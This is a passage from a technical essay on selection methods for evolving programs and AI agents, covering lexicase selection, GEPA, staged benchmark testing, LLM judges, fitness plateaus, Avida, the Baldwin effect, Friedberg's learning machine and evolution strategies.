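| 0.01 | 69 bits | 1,150 bits |
| 0.001 | 690 bits | 115,000 bits |

The long genomes never come close to the ideal. At a mutation rate of 0.01, only about 52% of the bits in a million-bit genome match it, compared with 50% by chance. Each bit is very weak evidence of what Alice wanted, but a million of them together carry more than 1,000 bits of message. Watkins compares this to an error-correcting code. Wei Dai found the same inverse-square relation by simulation.

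Without recombination, the capacity grows only in proportion to (log *N*)/*u*, where *N* is the population size and *u* is the mutation rate, because clones of one parent differ only in their new mutations. A recombining population gets near its capacity with about 1/(4*u*) members, or 250 at a mutation rate of 0.001. A cloning population would have to be exponentially larger to reach the same capacity.

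Most coding agents are clones with edits, so the lower limit seems to apply to them. But unlike Alice, software breeders can store an exact copy of a good agent. Mutation can't damage that copy, although a worse agent with a lucky score can still replace it. The high capacity Watkins describes also depends on the most favorable relation between genome and score. Watkins did not know how to design suitable encodings, and ordinary source code is far from suitable, because one wrong character can stop the program.

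### What an average leaves out

Sixty pass-or-fail results can hold up to 60 bits of information, but their average holds at most 5.9. An average of 50% could come from any of about 118 quadrillion combinations of solved tasks.

| Agent | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | pass | pass | pass | fail | 75% |
| Q | pass | pass | fail | fail | 50% |
| R | fail | fail | fail | pass | 25% |

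P solves every task that Q solves, while R is the only agent that solves task 4. But two-way tournaments based on the average choose Q in 33% of draws and R in 11%. A breeder who keeps only the two agents with the highest averages discards R and loses the only solution to task 4.

Lexicase selection avoids this by never calculating an average. To choose one parent, the program does the following:

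1. Put the tasks in random order and make the whole population candidates.
2. Look at the first task and keep only the candidates with the best result on it.
3. Repeat this with the next task and the remaining candidates.
4. Stop when one candidate is left. If several are left after the last task, choose one of them at random.

The program draws a new task order for every parent. In the example, R wins whenever task 4 comes first, which is 25% of the time, and P wins the other 75%. Q never wins, because P solves every task that Q solves, plus one more.

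*Lexicase Selection Parameter Analysis* (2024) cites studies in which lexicase outperformed tournaments and other rules on two standard collections of program-writing problems. Lexicase also kept more variety in which tasks agents failed. *Probabilistic Lexicase Selection* (2023) tested a more efficient version that uses selection probabilities. On one problem, number-io, it succeeded in 99 or 100 of 100 runs at each of three settings, but the best setting varied from problem to problem. *Was Tournament Selection All We Ever Needed?* (2025) is more critical of lexicase.

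The method is probably sensitive to noise. When only one agent passes the first task in the order, that result alone decides the selection, even if the agent passed by luck. An average would have given that result a weight of one in 60.

### GEPA and written feedback

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, use per-task results in a similar way to breed the prompts of systems built on language models. The weights of the models stay fixed. GEPA repeats these steps until it has used up its testing budget:

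1. For each task in a selection set, find the candidates with the highest score so far. Drop any candidate that another one matches or beats on everything.
2. Choose a parent from the rest, with a chance proportional to the number of tasks on which it is among the best.
3. Run the parent on a small batch of other tasks. Collect the scores, a record of what the system did, and written feedback such as compiler errors or the criteria it failed to meet.
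4. Ask a language model to work out what went wrong and rewrite one of the prompts.
5. Run the child on the same batch. If it scores better than its parent, add it to the pool and test it on the whole selection set.

At the end, GEPA returns the candidate with the best average score. In the example above, step 1 would remove Q, and step 2 would choose P 75% of the time and R 25%, the same probabilities as lexicase.

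Agrawal and colleagues tested GEPA on six benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, question answering and instruction following. With the small model Qwen3 8B, GEPA raised the average score from 45.2 to 54.9 in about 3,900 task runs. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that changes the model's weights, reached 48.9 with 24,000 runs, although it did better than GEPA on one of the mathematics benchmarks. With GPT-4.1 Mini, GEPA raised the average from 53.0 to 65.2, compared with 58.7 for MIPROv2, the leading earlier prompt optimizer.

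These comparisons change the feedback, the selection rule and much else at once. To isolate the effect of selection, Agrawal and colleagues changed only how GEPA chose parents and tested this with Qwen3 8B on four of the benchmarks.

| Parents | HotpotQA | IFBench | HoVer | PUPA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting prompts) | 42.3 | 36.9 | 35.3 | 80.8 | 48.8 |
| Always the best average | 58.3 | 30.4 | 45.3 | 85.5 | 54.9 |
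| The four best averages | 57.3 | 36.4 | 41.0 | 81.1 | 54.0 |
| The best on individual tasks | 62.3 | 38.6 | 52.3 | 91.9 | 61.3 |

Selecting candidates by their results on individual tasks, rather than by their average score, raised the improvement over the starting prompts from about 6 points to 12. In one search that Agrawal and colleagues illustrate, GEPA always chose the candidate with the best average, found one early improvement, and spent the rest of the budget trying to refine that candidate. This is good evidence for using per-task results, though it comes from only one small model.

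A failed test conveys at most one bit, while an error message may name the file, the line and the cause, details that no ranking can provide. Wang similarly notes that an agent may work for a long time on a hard benchmark and get "1 bit back" from the score. The limit on comparisons doesn't apply to a search that also uses error messages. But the messages help only if the program that makes the changes can interpret them, so they don't help random mutation.

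GEPA can also recombine prompts by taking different parts of a system from separate lineages. This raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score from 65.2 to 66.4 but lowered Qwen3 8B's from 54.9 to 52.4. Agrawal and colleagues suspect that they recombined prompts at the wrong time or too often for Qwen3 8B.

### Testing in stages

GEPA used most of its task runs to test candidates on the selection set, whose scores are used only to choose between them. Testing every candidate equally is wasteful when many are clearly bad, so breeders often start with a short test and give longer ones to the agents that do well.

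Zhang and colleagues did this in the Darwin Gödel Machine. On SWE-bench, each agent got 10 tasks, then another 50 if it could still edit code, which was similar to the early stages used by Yan and colleagues. An agent that solved more than 40% of these 60 tasks and ranked among the top two in the archive then got 140 more, for a total of 200. Zhang and colleagues chose the 40% threshold after seeing how noisy the scores were in preliminary runs.

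For an agent near 50%, the standard error of a single score is 6.5 points with 60 tasks and 3.5 with 200. Testing all 80 new agents on 200 tasks would take 16,000 task runs. Testing in stages takes at most 4,800 runs, plus 140 for each agent that reaches the last stage.

Early stages can reject good agents by accident. On Polyglot, an agent had to solve more than 40% of the first 10 tasks to be tested on the other 50. An agent with a true success rate of 50% would pass that threshold only 62% of the time on 10 random tasks, but 92% of the time on 60. A short test is therefore safer for detecting broken agents than for comparing working ones.

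### A model that ranks the candidates

Fu and colleagues put a different kind of quick test before the slower one. In their system, SIFT, a language model compares each new agent's source code with that of up to ten strong agents from the archive, one at a time, and picks the agent it rates higher in each pair. These comparisons use only the code, not the benchmark tasks or results. ELITE also evaluates code, but SIFT combines its code comparisons with test scores.

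SIFT turns the preferences into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, an old method for ranking competitors from the results of individual matches. Each agent has a strength θ, and the probability that the judge prefers agent *i* to agent *j* is

$$P(i \succ j)=\frac{\theta_i}{\theta_i+\theta_j}$$

The program looks for the strengths that best explain all the preferences so far. It then chooses parents at random, favoring agents that rank well by strength and by test score and that haven't already been parents many times. Until an agent has been tested, the program uses its parent's score so that slow tests don't hold up the search.

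One comparison costs about 4 cents, so ten cost less than 50 cents, while a 50-task Polyglot test costs $6. SIFT started from the Darwin Gödel Machine's first agent, which solved 14.2% of all 225 Polyglot tasks. With a strong judge, GPT-5.4, SIFT reached 35.1%, and three further runs ended between 32.0% and 35.6%. It reached 31.6% with a weaker judge and 29.8% without a judge. The Darwin Gödel Machine itself had reached 30.7%. By Wang's rule of thumb, the standard error of such differences is about 3 points, so the gain from the weaker judge could easily be noise. The evidence for the strong judge is better, since all four of its runs beat the single run without a judge.

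A second experiment, on TerminalBench's command-line tasks, shows how misleading a search score can be. Fu and colleagues ran one search with a judge and one without, each guided by 50 tasks. They then tested the chosen agents three times on all 89 tasks.

| Agent | Search score, out of 50 | Average on the full test, out of 89 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 14 | 26.0 |
| Judge's favorite | 18 | 32.7 |
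| Top score, search with judge | 19 | 25.0 |
| Top score, search without judge | 19 | 26.0 |

Both top scorers appeared to solve five more tasks than the starting agent, but neither was better than it on the full test. The judge's choice had a slightly lower search score but a real advantage on the full test. The judge had reviewed the code of the top scorer from the same search and found that its main new feature, which checked the agent's own work, was off by default. It had also flagged a rewritten tool for running commands as a serious risk.

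There was only one search of each kind, but a wider check of the judge's ranking agrees with this result. Fu and colleagues ran 20 agents from the judged search on the full test, and the judge's ranking had a correlation of 0.72 with their scores. A weaker judge, GPT-5, reached 0.71 in its own search, but its ordering of its top five agents was no better than chance. In the Polyglot search with open-weight models, the correlation was 0.68 when the judge saw complete files and only 0.40 when it saw lists of changes.

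As with ELITE, only the benchmark could show that the agents had improved. Fu and colleagues also point out that a single strength per agent can hide trade-offs, for example when a change helps with long debugging sessions but makes simple syntax repairs worse. An average score can hide them too.

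## Tests that almost every agent fails

Nearly every agent scores zero on a very hard test, so the scores can't guide selection. Lamb, in *Self-improving intelligence*, didn't want to start from nothing because without "granular enough comparisons" the breeder could only wait to get lucky. Adding tasks will eventually separate an agent that solves 50% of them from one that solves 52%, but it won't separate two agents that solve none.

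A plateau is a region of possible agents that all receive the same score. A search stalls when many generations pass without any improvement in the score. It can also stall for other reasons than a plateau, such as premature convergence, so a flat score doesn't prove that the population is on a plateau.

On a plateau, where all agents score the same, selection is random. In the population-genetics model of Paixão and colleagues, a mutant that scores the same as everyone else takes over a population of *N* with probability 1/*N*. In a population of 100 that is 1%, whether the mutant is one mutation away from a much better score or has just lost something its descendants will need. Even a small advantage in score (2βΔ*f* = 0.1 in the model's formula) would raise the chance to 9.5%.

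### Five parts, together or one by one

Suppose an agent needs five parts to solve a task, and each missing part appears in one offspring in 100. For a coding agent, the parts might be ways to find the right file, reproduce the fault, edit the code, run the tests and submit the result. If all five have to appear in the same child, the chance is

$$\left(\frac{1}{100}\right)^5 = 10^{-10}$$

or one in ten billion.

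Now suppose the judge gives a point for each part and the breeder keeps every part once it appears. At first, any of the five would raise the score, so the wait for one of them is about 100/5 = 20 offspring. The next takes about 100/4, and so on:

$$\frac{100}{5}+\frac{100}{4}+\frac{100}{3}+\frac{100}{2}+\frac{100}{1}\approx 228$$

This calculation assumes that the parts appear independently and in any order, that each raises the score on its own, that the score has no noise, and that no child loses a part. If each part worked only after the previous one was in place, the average would be 500 offspring, which is still very few.

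The ten-billion figure also depends on the unstated assumption that children never inherit parts that earned no points. But a child that has two useful parts and still scores zero can replace a parent that also scores zero, then pass both parts on. Selection neither favors nor opposes such changes, which biologists call neutral drift. How much drift helps depends on how often children lose useful parts their parents had. The table gives average waits when a single parent has one child at a time and the child replaces the parent unless it scores lower.

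| Chance that a child loses a given part | Offspring needed if each part scores | Offspring needed if only the full set scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 228 | 228 |
| 1% | 234 | 861 |
| 10% | about 310 | about 400,000 |
| 50% | about 2,200 | about 356 million |
| 99% | 10 billion | 10 billion |

The figure of one in ten billion is right only in the last row, where a child's parts don't depend on its parent's. In the top row, scoring the parts makes no difference. Partial credit helps by letting the breeder reject children that have lost useful parts, not by making those parts appear sooner. That matters most in the middle rows. Evolving programs probably belong there, because a random edit is more likely to break a working part than to create a missing one.

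### How long a plateau takes to cross

Five parts that are each present or absent have only 32 combinations, so drift can find the right one quickly when losses are rare. Larger plateaus are much harder. Antipov and Doerr (2018), in *Precise Runtime Analysis for Plateaus*, proved how long a simple search needs on one. Their test counts the 1s in a string of *n* bits, as OneMax does, but it gives the same score to every string that has between one and *k* wrong bits. The last *k* corrections therefore earn nothing until all of them are in place. The search has one parent and one child, and it accepts ties. For large *n* and a fixed *k*, the average number of tests is close to

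$$\frac{n^k}{k!\;\Pr[1\le\alpha\le k]}$$

where α is the number of bits that a mutation flips. The term *n*ᵏ/*k*! is roughly the number of strings on the plateau, so the search has to wander for about as many steps as there are places to look.

With 100 bits, a plateau of *k* = 5 and a 1% chance of flipping each bit, the formula gives about 130 million tests. If strings with one to four wrong bits scored worse than those with five, rather than the same, the search would have to flip all five bits in one mutation, which would take about 26 billion tests. Drifting across the plateau is about 200 times faster, but 130 million tests is still far too many when each test of an agent takes minutes and costs money. Changing the mutation rate hardly helps, since flipping exactly one bit every time only lowers the figure to 83 million.

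In the worst case, the plateau is everything except one perfect solution. Researchers call this the needle in a haystack. Doerr and Kelley (2023), in *Fourier Analysis Meets Runtime Analysis*, derived the exact average for the same kind of search when each bit flips with probability *p*:

$$\text{average number of tests}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\binom{n}{i}}{1-(1-2p)^{i}}$$

For 20 bits and *p* = 1/20, this comes to about 1.7 million tests. There are only 1,048,576 possible strings, so drifting from parent to child is slower than guessing at random.

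Doerr and Kelley also studied tests that reward blocks of bits in a fixed order. If the judge gives a point for each correct block of five, the formula predicts that the first block takes about 157 tests. Later blocks take somewhat longer because the program rejects any child that breaks a finished block. All 20 bits take about 960 tests, compared with 1.7 million for the needle.

### Fifty populations that never found EQU

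These proofs concern bit strings with convenient rewards. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) compared different rewards for evolving programs. It used Avida, a platform for digital organisms that copy themselves with occasional errors and compete for processor time. The researchers chose which calculations earned extra processor time and kept those rewards the same throughout a run, so the rewards worked much like a fixed test, although nobody picks the parents in Avida.

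An organism's genome was a list of instructions from a set of 26. Each population started with 3,600 copies of a hand-written ancestor 50 instructions long. Fifteen of the instructions copied the program, and the other 35 did nothing. A copy of the ancestor had 0.225 mutations on average, and a run lasted almost 16,000 of the ancestor's generations.

The hardest calculation was EQU, short for "equals". An organism had to read two 32-bit strings and output a 1 wherever they matched and a 0 wherever they differed. A single wrong bit meant no reward. Of the 26 instructions, only nand performs logic. It gives 0 if both inputs are 1, and otherwise 1. EQU requires at least five nand operations in the right arrangement, and the shortest program the researchers could write for it had 19 instructions.

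Eight simpler logic functions also earned rewards. The two easiest doubled an organism's processing speed, and harder ones multiplied it by 4, 8 or 16. EQU multiplied it by 32. An organism that performed several functions got the product of their rewards, but repeating a function earned nothing more. The researchers then removed some of the rewards and left everything else unchanged.

| Functions that earned rewards | Populations that evolved EQU |
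|---|---|
| All nine | 23 of 50 (46%) |
| All except one or two of the simpler ones | 124 of 360 (34%) |
| Only EQU | 0 of 50 |

The populations in the last row had more chances to find EQU than those rewarded for all nine functions. They tested an average of 21.5 million genotypes each, compared with 12.2 million, because their genomes tended to be smaller and their generations shorter. Zero successes in 50 runs doesn't prove that EQU can't evolve without help, since a true success rate of up to about 6% would be compatible with that result. Selection also still favored organisms that copied themselves faster, which may have removed instructions that EQU could have used later.

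The simpler functions helped because EQU reused their code. Lenski and colleagues disabled each instruction, one at a time, in the first EQU organism of one population. EQU needed 35 of the organism's 60 instructions, and simpler functions also needed 22 of those 35. But no particular simpler function was essential, since each was missing from at least one of the 23 organisms whose offspring first performed EQU. Those 23 organisms could each do between four and eight of the simpler functions.

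Some of the steps that led to EQU also lowered fitness. In the population the researchers traced in detail, EQU appeared after 111 steps, where a step is a generation in which a child differed genetically from its parent. Of these, 45 raised fitness, 48 were neutral and 18 were harmful. Two of the harmful steps cut fitness by more than half. One of those two destroyed the organism's ability to perform NAND, a simple function, and the next mutation produced EQU. When the researchers reversed the harmful mutation, EQU disappeared. In two more of the 23 successful populations, EQU depended on a harmful mutation one step earlier.

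A breeder who kept only the top fifth of each generation would probably have discarded all three of those ancestors. In Avida they reproduced, because a slow organism can still leave offspring before a neighbor's child replaces it. So strict selection can make stalling worse even when the test gives partial credit.

### Learning as a slope

Learning can provide partial credit without a list of steps. In *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, Hinton and Nowlan (1987) rewarded only one perfect solution but let each organism try to complete it during its life. Biologists call this the Baldwin effect, after the psychologist James Mark Baldwin, who proposed in 1896 that learning could guide evolution in this way even though children don't inherit what their parents learned.

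In the model, an organism is a small neural network with 20 possible connections, and only one arrangement of them is any good. Each connection has a gene with the value 1 (correct), 0 (incorrect) or ? (undecided). The organism sets its undecided connections at random, up to 1,000 times, and stops if it hits on the right combination. Turney, in *How to Shift Bias*, gives the remaining details. The population had 1,000 organisms, and at the start a quarter of the genes were 1s, a quarter were 0s and half were undecided. An organism that succeeded after *i* guesses had fitness

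$$F = 1 + \frac{19\,(1000-i)}{1000}$$

and one that never succeeded had a fitness of 1.

This formula turns the needle into a slope. For organisms whose other genes are all correct, the average fitness works out as follows:

| Undecided genes | 20 | 15 | 10 | 9 | 5 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average fitness | 1.0 | 1.3 | 7.9 | 11.6 | 19.4 | 20 |

A single 0 makes success impossible, however long the organism guesses. Only about three of the first 1,000 organisms would have had no 0s (0.75²⁰ is 0.3%), but that was enough for selection to act on. In *Cooperation as well as learning* (Houghton, 2024), a commentary on the model, the 0s are gone after about 20 generations, leaving roughly 55% 1s and 45% undecided genes. Hinton and Nowlan reported that evolution without learning never solved the problem.

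The undecided genes persisted because an organism with five of them needs only about 32 guesses, so settling the rest would barely raise its score. Turney cites a longer run by Harvey in which the share of undecided genes continued to fall over 500 generations but never reached zero. Mitchell and Forrest (1993), in *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life*, point out that if learning were too easy, selection would hardly favor inborn solutions.

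The claim that the problem is unsolvable without learning was wrong. Santos, Szathmáry and Fontanari (2014), in *Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution*, ran the model with only 1s and 0s. In 14 of 100 runs, the perfect genotype took over the population of 1,000 within 150 generations. With about 10,000 organisms, success was almost certain. The perfect genotype can spread faster than mating breaks it up, contrary to what Hinton and Nowlan had argued. A perfect organism is 20 times as likely as any other to be picked as a parent, and about one in 19 of its children with a random partner is also perfect. On average it leaves more than one perfect child, so the number of perfect organisms grows.

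Santos and colleagues also counted the tests. A thousand organisms with a thousand guesses each can test up to a million guesses per generation, about as many as there are possible arrangements of the network. Without learning, a population of 100,000 organisms solved the problem in 28 generations on average, about as long as the learning population took, with a tenth as many tests per generation. The learning population's speed also depended on the original settings. With 30 genes instead of 20 and the same 1,000 guesses, it would need more than 1,000 generations.

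The model shows how learning can create a slope, but the slope saves effort only if making a guess takes much less work than producing a new organism. Hinton and Nowlan assumed that it does, which is reasonable for animals. For software agents, it depends on the task. A coding agent that can run a quick check and try again may turn a near miss into a pass, while one that needs an hour-long simulation for every attempt gains much less. The agent also has to recognize a correct answer when it finds one, as Hinton and Nowlan noted about their organisms.

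Houghton got a similar slope from cooperation. Organisms with no ability to learn met in random groups of four, and a group succeeded if, for each of the 20 genes, at least one member had the correct version. The average number of correct genes rose quickly to 16 and then much more slowly toward 20. At an average of 16, groups already succeed 97% of the time, so a member with more correct genes barely improves its group's chances.

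### Easier tasks first

Researchers who evolve robot controllers call the start-up version of this difficulty the bootstrap problem. Suppose a robot has to fetch a ball, and one random controller in a million can do it. A breeder who tests 100 controllers in each of 100 generations has about a 1% chance of seeing a success. Until one succeeds, every controller scores zero, so the breeder has no basis for choosing among them.

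The usual remedy is to begin with an easier task. If one random controller in 100 can reach the ball, the breeder can select for that first. If one in 100 of that controller's mutated offspring can also pick the ball up, and one in 100 of the next generation can also bring it back, all three steps take about 300 tests. The example uses invented numbers and assumes that a controller with one skill needs only a small change to gain the next.

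In 1997, Faustino Gomez and Risto Miikkulainen evolved neural networks to control a simulated predator. When they evolved networks directly on the full task of catching moving prey, the predators tended to settle into mechanical habits such as moving back and forth. Gomez and Miikkulainen then started with easier chases and gradually made them harder. At each new stage they evolved modifications to the best network so far, which restored some variety after the population had converged. The predators evolved this way were more effective and coped better with new situations.

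Avida went on rewarding simple functions after harder ones had evolved, so an organism that lost a simple function also lost the reward for it. But a robot breeder who stages the tasks, dropping the first once the population has passed it, no longer selects for that skill unless the next task depends on it. Staging also changes the test during the search, as Lamb planned, so scores from different stages aren't comparable.

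### Somebody has to guess the steps

To reward intermediate steps, a designer must know or guess what they are. Lenski and colleagues anticipated the complaint that they had "stacked the deck" by choosing a function that could be built from simpler useful ones. They replied that evolutionary theory requires exactly that. This is a good answer for biology, where the question is whether complex features can evolve through useful intermediates. A breeder has the harder job of finding those intermediates for a task that no agent has solved yet.

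The guesses about what to reward don't all have to be right. Removing one or two of Avida's simpler rewards lowered the success rate only from 46% to 34%, a difference that could be due to chance. When there are many overlapping routes to the goal, a long list of small rewards can still work with a few bad entries. Relying on only a few rewards is riskier. Krcah rewarded creatures for lifting their lowest block, which he guessed was a sign of jumping, and got poles that toppled over. In the worst case, deceptive rewards lead the population away from the best solution.

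Even a correct list of steps can mislead if the steps are weighted wrongly. In the population that Lenski and colleagues traced, the mutation that produced EQU also destroyed the AND function. Gaining EQU multiplied the organism's speed by 32 and losing AND divided it by 4, so these two changes alone made the organism 8 times faster. If every function had doubled the speed, the gain and the loss would have canceled out. Breeders of coding agents use plain averages, which have this weakness because the hardest task counts no more than the easiest.

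When agents can learn during their lives, nobody has to guess which intermediate steps to reward. Hinton and Nowlan's organisms got more credit the sooner they found the solution, and that was enough to favor genotypes closer to it. Together, the organisms made up to a million attempts per generation.

### Starting from an agent that already works

Lamb's own remedy was to start with a hand-built seed, partly because it was easier to think of challenges for a creature with some basic intelligence. In the five-part example, if the breeder builds three of the parts by hand and protects them from mutation, the chance that a child has all five rises from one in ten billion to one in 10,000.

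A hand-built seed is not always enough. Avida's ancestor was hand-built and could copy itself efficiently from the start, yet all 50 of the populations that failed to evolve EQU began with it. A seed helps only if it starts the population at a point where the test already scores better agents above worse ones. Every descendant also inherits the choices of the seed's builder. And Lamb still had to write most of the seed, which may have been harder than breeding from it.

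Breeders of coding agents now start with an agent that is mostly a pretrained language model. The first agent of the Darwin Gödel Machine solved 20% of its SWE-bench tasks before any selection. At that rate, an agent that attempts 60 random tasks almost never scores zero. An agent that could solve one task in 1,000 would score zero on the same test 94% of the time, and a population of such agents would be on a plateau from the first generation.

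A language model that understands a task can also write several parts together because they belong together, which random mutation cannot do. The calculation for five parts treats each one as a separate accident, so the model's chance of producing all five at once can be vastly higher than one in ten billion.

Pretraining seems to help even when the changes are random. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added random noise to the weights of pretrained models and counted how often the result did better on a task. Improvements were very rare around small models but common around large ones. With Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, which has about 7 billion weights, they tried 5,000 random changes, kept the best variants and let them vote on the answers. On the Countdown number puzzles, this was competitive with reinforcement learning and with an evolution strategy, even though it used only one generation.

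The effect isn't universal. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) repeated this kind of search on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and found improved variants of 12 out of 18 models. On average, a fifth of the 20 candidates it checked per model still did better on held-out problems. Its explanation is that random changes of a fixed size succeed only when a wide region of weights produces the behavior. If the region is narrow, a pretrained model is no better a starting point for random search than Lamb's seed would have been.

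Pretrained models therefore solve most of Lamb's start-up problem for tasks close to what they can already do. But if an agent passes 30 of its 60 tasks and every variant fails the other 30, those 30 still provide no guidance. On a pass-or-fail task, a repair that fixes four of five faults scores zero, just like an empty patch, so each unsolved task can still have its own plateau.

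## When small changes to an agent do nothing or break it

A finer score can't solve every problem of coarseness, because programs also respond coarsely to change. Changing one character in an agent's source code will often either leave its behavior exactly the same or make it crash. Variation granularity is the size of the change in behavior produced by the smallest change to a genotype. Breeding works best when small changes to the genotype cause small changes in behavior, and works badly when they have no effect or break the agent.

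The cleaning robots from the first section had coarse genotypes, in which the smallest possible change was to flip one bit. Flipping one bit of D gained two rooms, and flipping one bit of A lost nine. If the genotypes had been lists of real numbers, the breeder could have changed one number by 0.01.

Small changes are useful when the score varies smoothly with changes to the agent. Every direction that raises the score then has an opposite that lowers it, so a small enough random change raises it about half the time. But if 60% of edits to a program do nothing, 39.9% break it and 0.1% improve it, the breeder has to test about 1,000 children for each improvement. Even perfectly accurate scoring would not reduce that number, because about 600 of the children would still match their parent and 399 would still be broken.

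### A warning about evolving code

One member of the *Self-improving intelligence* thread warned Lamb to choose a system that "avoids quantization effects". A small change to a design parameter should never cause a large change in behavior, and ideally it should always cause some change. The member added that large systems are less likely to get stuck, because the more parameters a system has, the less likely it is that every possible direction is blocked.

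Adding parameters makes it less likely that small changes are blocked in every direction, but only if the directions are independent. If each direction had a 90% chance of being blocked, all of them would be blocked 35% of the time with 10 parameters and about once in 38,000 times with 100. On a plateau, all the small changes fail for the same reason, so extra parameters don't help.

Lamb answered that the creatures were supposed to rewrite their own source code, and saw no way to enforce such a constraint on them. Many early changes would produce syntax errors or infinite loops, which Lamb was counting on the creatures to learn to avoid.

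The other member thought evolving code was "far too abrupt and quantized to work well with evolution" and preferred to evolve the weights of neural networks with evolution strategies. Mutations to these weights can still have almost no effect, because many networks use a squashing function, which flattens out for large inputs. With the standard S-shaped curve, raising a neuron's input from 10 to 11 changes its output only from 0.99995 to 0.99998. The member recommended functions made of straight pieces, which don't flatten out in this way.

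Lamb was right that nobody can guarantee small effects from small edits to ordinary code. The difficulty was also much older than the thread.

### Friedberg's learning machine

Richard Friedberg ran into this problem in 1957, when he tried to make a computer learn to write programs. The Harvard Crimson's *Friedberg Finds Computer Shows Ability to 'Learn'* described the work the following January, when he was a second-year medical student. He had spent the previous summer at IBM's research center in Poughkeepsie, using an IBM 704 to simulate a simple computer called Herman, along with a "teacher" and a "learner".

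Minsky, in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961), outlined the procedure:

1. A generator produces a program of 64 instructions for the simulated computer.
2. The program attempts a simple problem, such as combining two stored bits with AND and putting the result in a given place.
3. The machine records only success or failure.
4. Each success makes the instructions in that program more likely to appear in the same places in later programs.

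The machine credited individual instructions instead of choosing whole programs as parents, so this was not quite breeding. But it did have an external judge, which reported only results.

The machine solved some extremely simple problems, but took roughly 1,000 times longer than chance would have. Friedberg told The Harvard Crimson that he was "not satisfied by the way it came about". He compared his progress to that of the first person to notice paper sticking to a comb, who was still a long way from radio.

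The machine learned more slowly than guessing would have, partly because it changed one instruction at a time. Suppose a task depends on two of the 64 instructions. On average, only one random change in 32 affects either of them, and the other 31 trials repeat a test that has already failed. A program that drew 64 new instructions every time would try a new pair on every trial, so it would be about 32 times faster. Learning was also slow because a success rewarded even the 62 instructions that had nothing to do with it.

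Friedberg, Dunham and North (1959), in *A Learning Machine*, tried to improve the results by changing the generator and the scoring of instructions, and by starting some runs with a few useful instructions. The machine then did only a little worse than chance. They also ran versions without the scoring and concluded that scoring individual instructions could help a machine learn.

Minsky disagreed. He thought each improvement had merely made the search take larger and more random steps, which brought it closer to guessing. He wanted to see the learning mechanism beat chance at least once before he credited it. The two sides were using different baselines, so both could be right. Grading may have helped this machine compared with the same machine without grading, even though both did worse than random guessing.

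Friedberg and colleagues had more success when they split problems into parts and handled the parts in order of difficulty. Minsky pointed out that this approach didn't use the scoring of instructions.

### Minsky's mesa phenomenon

Minsky wrote that in a hard problem, adjusting one parameter slightly tends to have either no effect on performance or a very large one. He called this the "mesa phenomenon", after the flat-topped hills with steep sides. The space of possible programs is then mostly flat ground broken by cliffs. A search that takes small steps wanders on the flat ground and finds little to guide it. Steps large enough to be useful are too large for hill-climbing, the method of making small changes and keeping the ones that help.

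Minsky believed that for really difficult problems, finding any significant peak at all was usually harder than avoiding getting stuck on a low one. Many people at the time thought getting stuck was the main danger.

Minsky also argued that a comparator that picks the better of two trials "cannot alone give any improvement over exhaustive search", however good it is. The same limit applies to every external judge. The search also needs a way to pick new trials that resemble the successful ones in a useful sense. Minsky called this a "heuristic connection", and suggested that hill-climbing might still work on a difficult problem if the search used a different connection. In breeding, mutation provides the connection, since it determines which agents are one step apart. Even a completely accurate judge can be of little use if every child is either a copy of its parents or broken.

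### Smoothing the cliffs with noise

Evolution strategies of the kind the forum member recommended keep the changes small and smooth the score instead. They score many slightly altered copies of an agent and use the average, which changes gradually even where a single agent's score jumps. Minsky described an early relative of this method, in which each parameter "jitters" around its current value. The machine correlates the jitter with changes in the output and slowly moves the value in the better direction.

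Let *R*(θ) be the score of an agent with weights θ. The strategy tries to maximize the average score of noisy copies,

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon\sim N(0,I)}\big[R(\theta+\sigma\varepsilon)\big]$$

where ε is random noise from a standard bell curve and σ sets its size. The gradient of this average is

$$\nabla J(\theta)=\frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[R(\theta+\sigma\varepsilon)\,\varepsilon\big]$$

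The derivation for a single weight takes three steps:

1. The weight *x* of a noisy copy follows a bell curve *g*(*x*) centered on θ, so *J*(θ) is the integral of *R*(*x*)*g*(*x*).
2. Moving θ shifts the bell curve but leaves *R*(*x*) unchanged. Only *g* has to be differentiated, and its derivative with respect to θ is *g*(*x*)(*x* − θ)/σ².
3. Because *x* − θ = σε, the extra factor is ε/σ, which gives the formula.

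Nothing in these steps requires *R* to have a slope of its own. With *N* copies, the program estimates the gradient as

$$\frac{1}{N\sigma}\sum_{n=1}^{N}R_n\,\varepsilon_n$$

Qiu and colleagues used this update, apart from the rescaling of scores and the factor 1/σ, which they included in the step size.

Suppose an agent has one weight, θ, and passes its test, scoring 1 instead of 0, only if θ is at least 1. At θ = 0, a small change to the weight doesn't affect the score. But if we make copies by adding normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ = 1 to the weight, about 16% of them pass, and the average score has a slope of 0.24. If four copies draw the noise values −1.1, −0.6, 0.3 and 1.4, only the last one passes, so the estimated slope is 1.4/4 = 0.35. With a step size of 1, the weight moves to 0.35, and 26% of the next round's copies should pass.

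The method works because some copies land beyond the cliff. If the flat region is too wide, no copy gets that far, so every copy scores zero and the weight doesn't change. The table gives the average wait for a first success with 30 copies per round.

| Distance to the cliff | Copies that pass | Average wait, in rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1σ | 16% | 1 |
| 2σ | 2.3% | 2 |
| 3σ | 0.13% | 25 |
| 4σ | 0.003% | about 1,050 |
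| 5σ | 0.00003% | about 116,000 |
| 6σ | 0.0000001% | about 34 million |

Doubling σ would turn a distance of 6σ into one of 3σ, but larger noise also makes precise solutions harder to keep. Suppose weights from 0 to 0.2 score 1, weights from 3 to 7 score 0.6, and all others score 0. With σ = 1, the average score is 0.08 at the center of the narrow region and 0.57 at the center of the wide one. An evolution strategy would select the wide region, even though the best agents there score lower. This helps if the agent has to tolerate disturbance but hurts if the only correct solution requires precise weights.

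### Smoothing applied to language models

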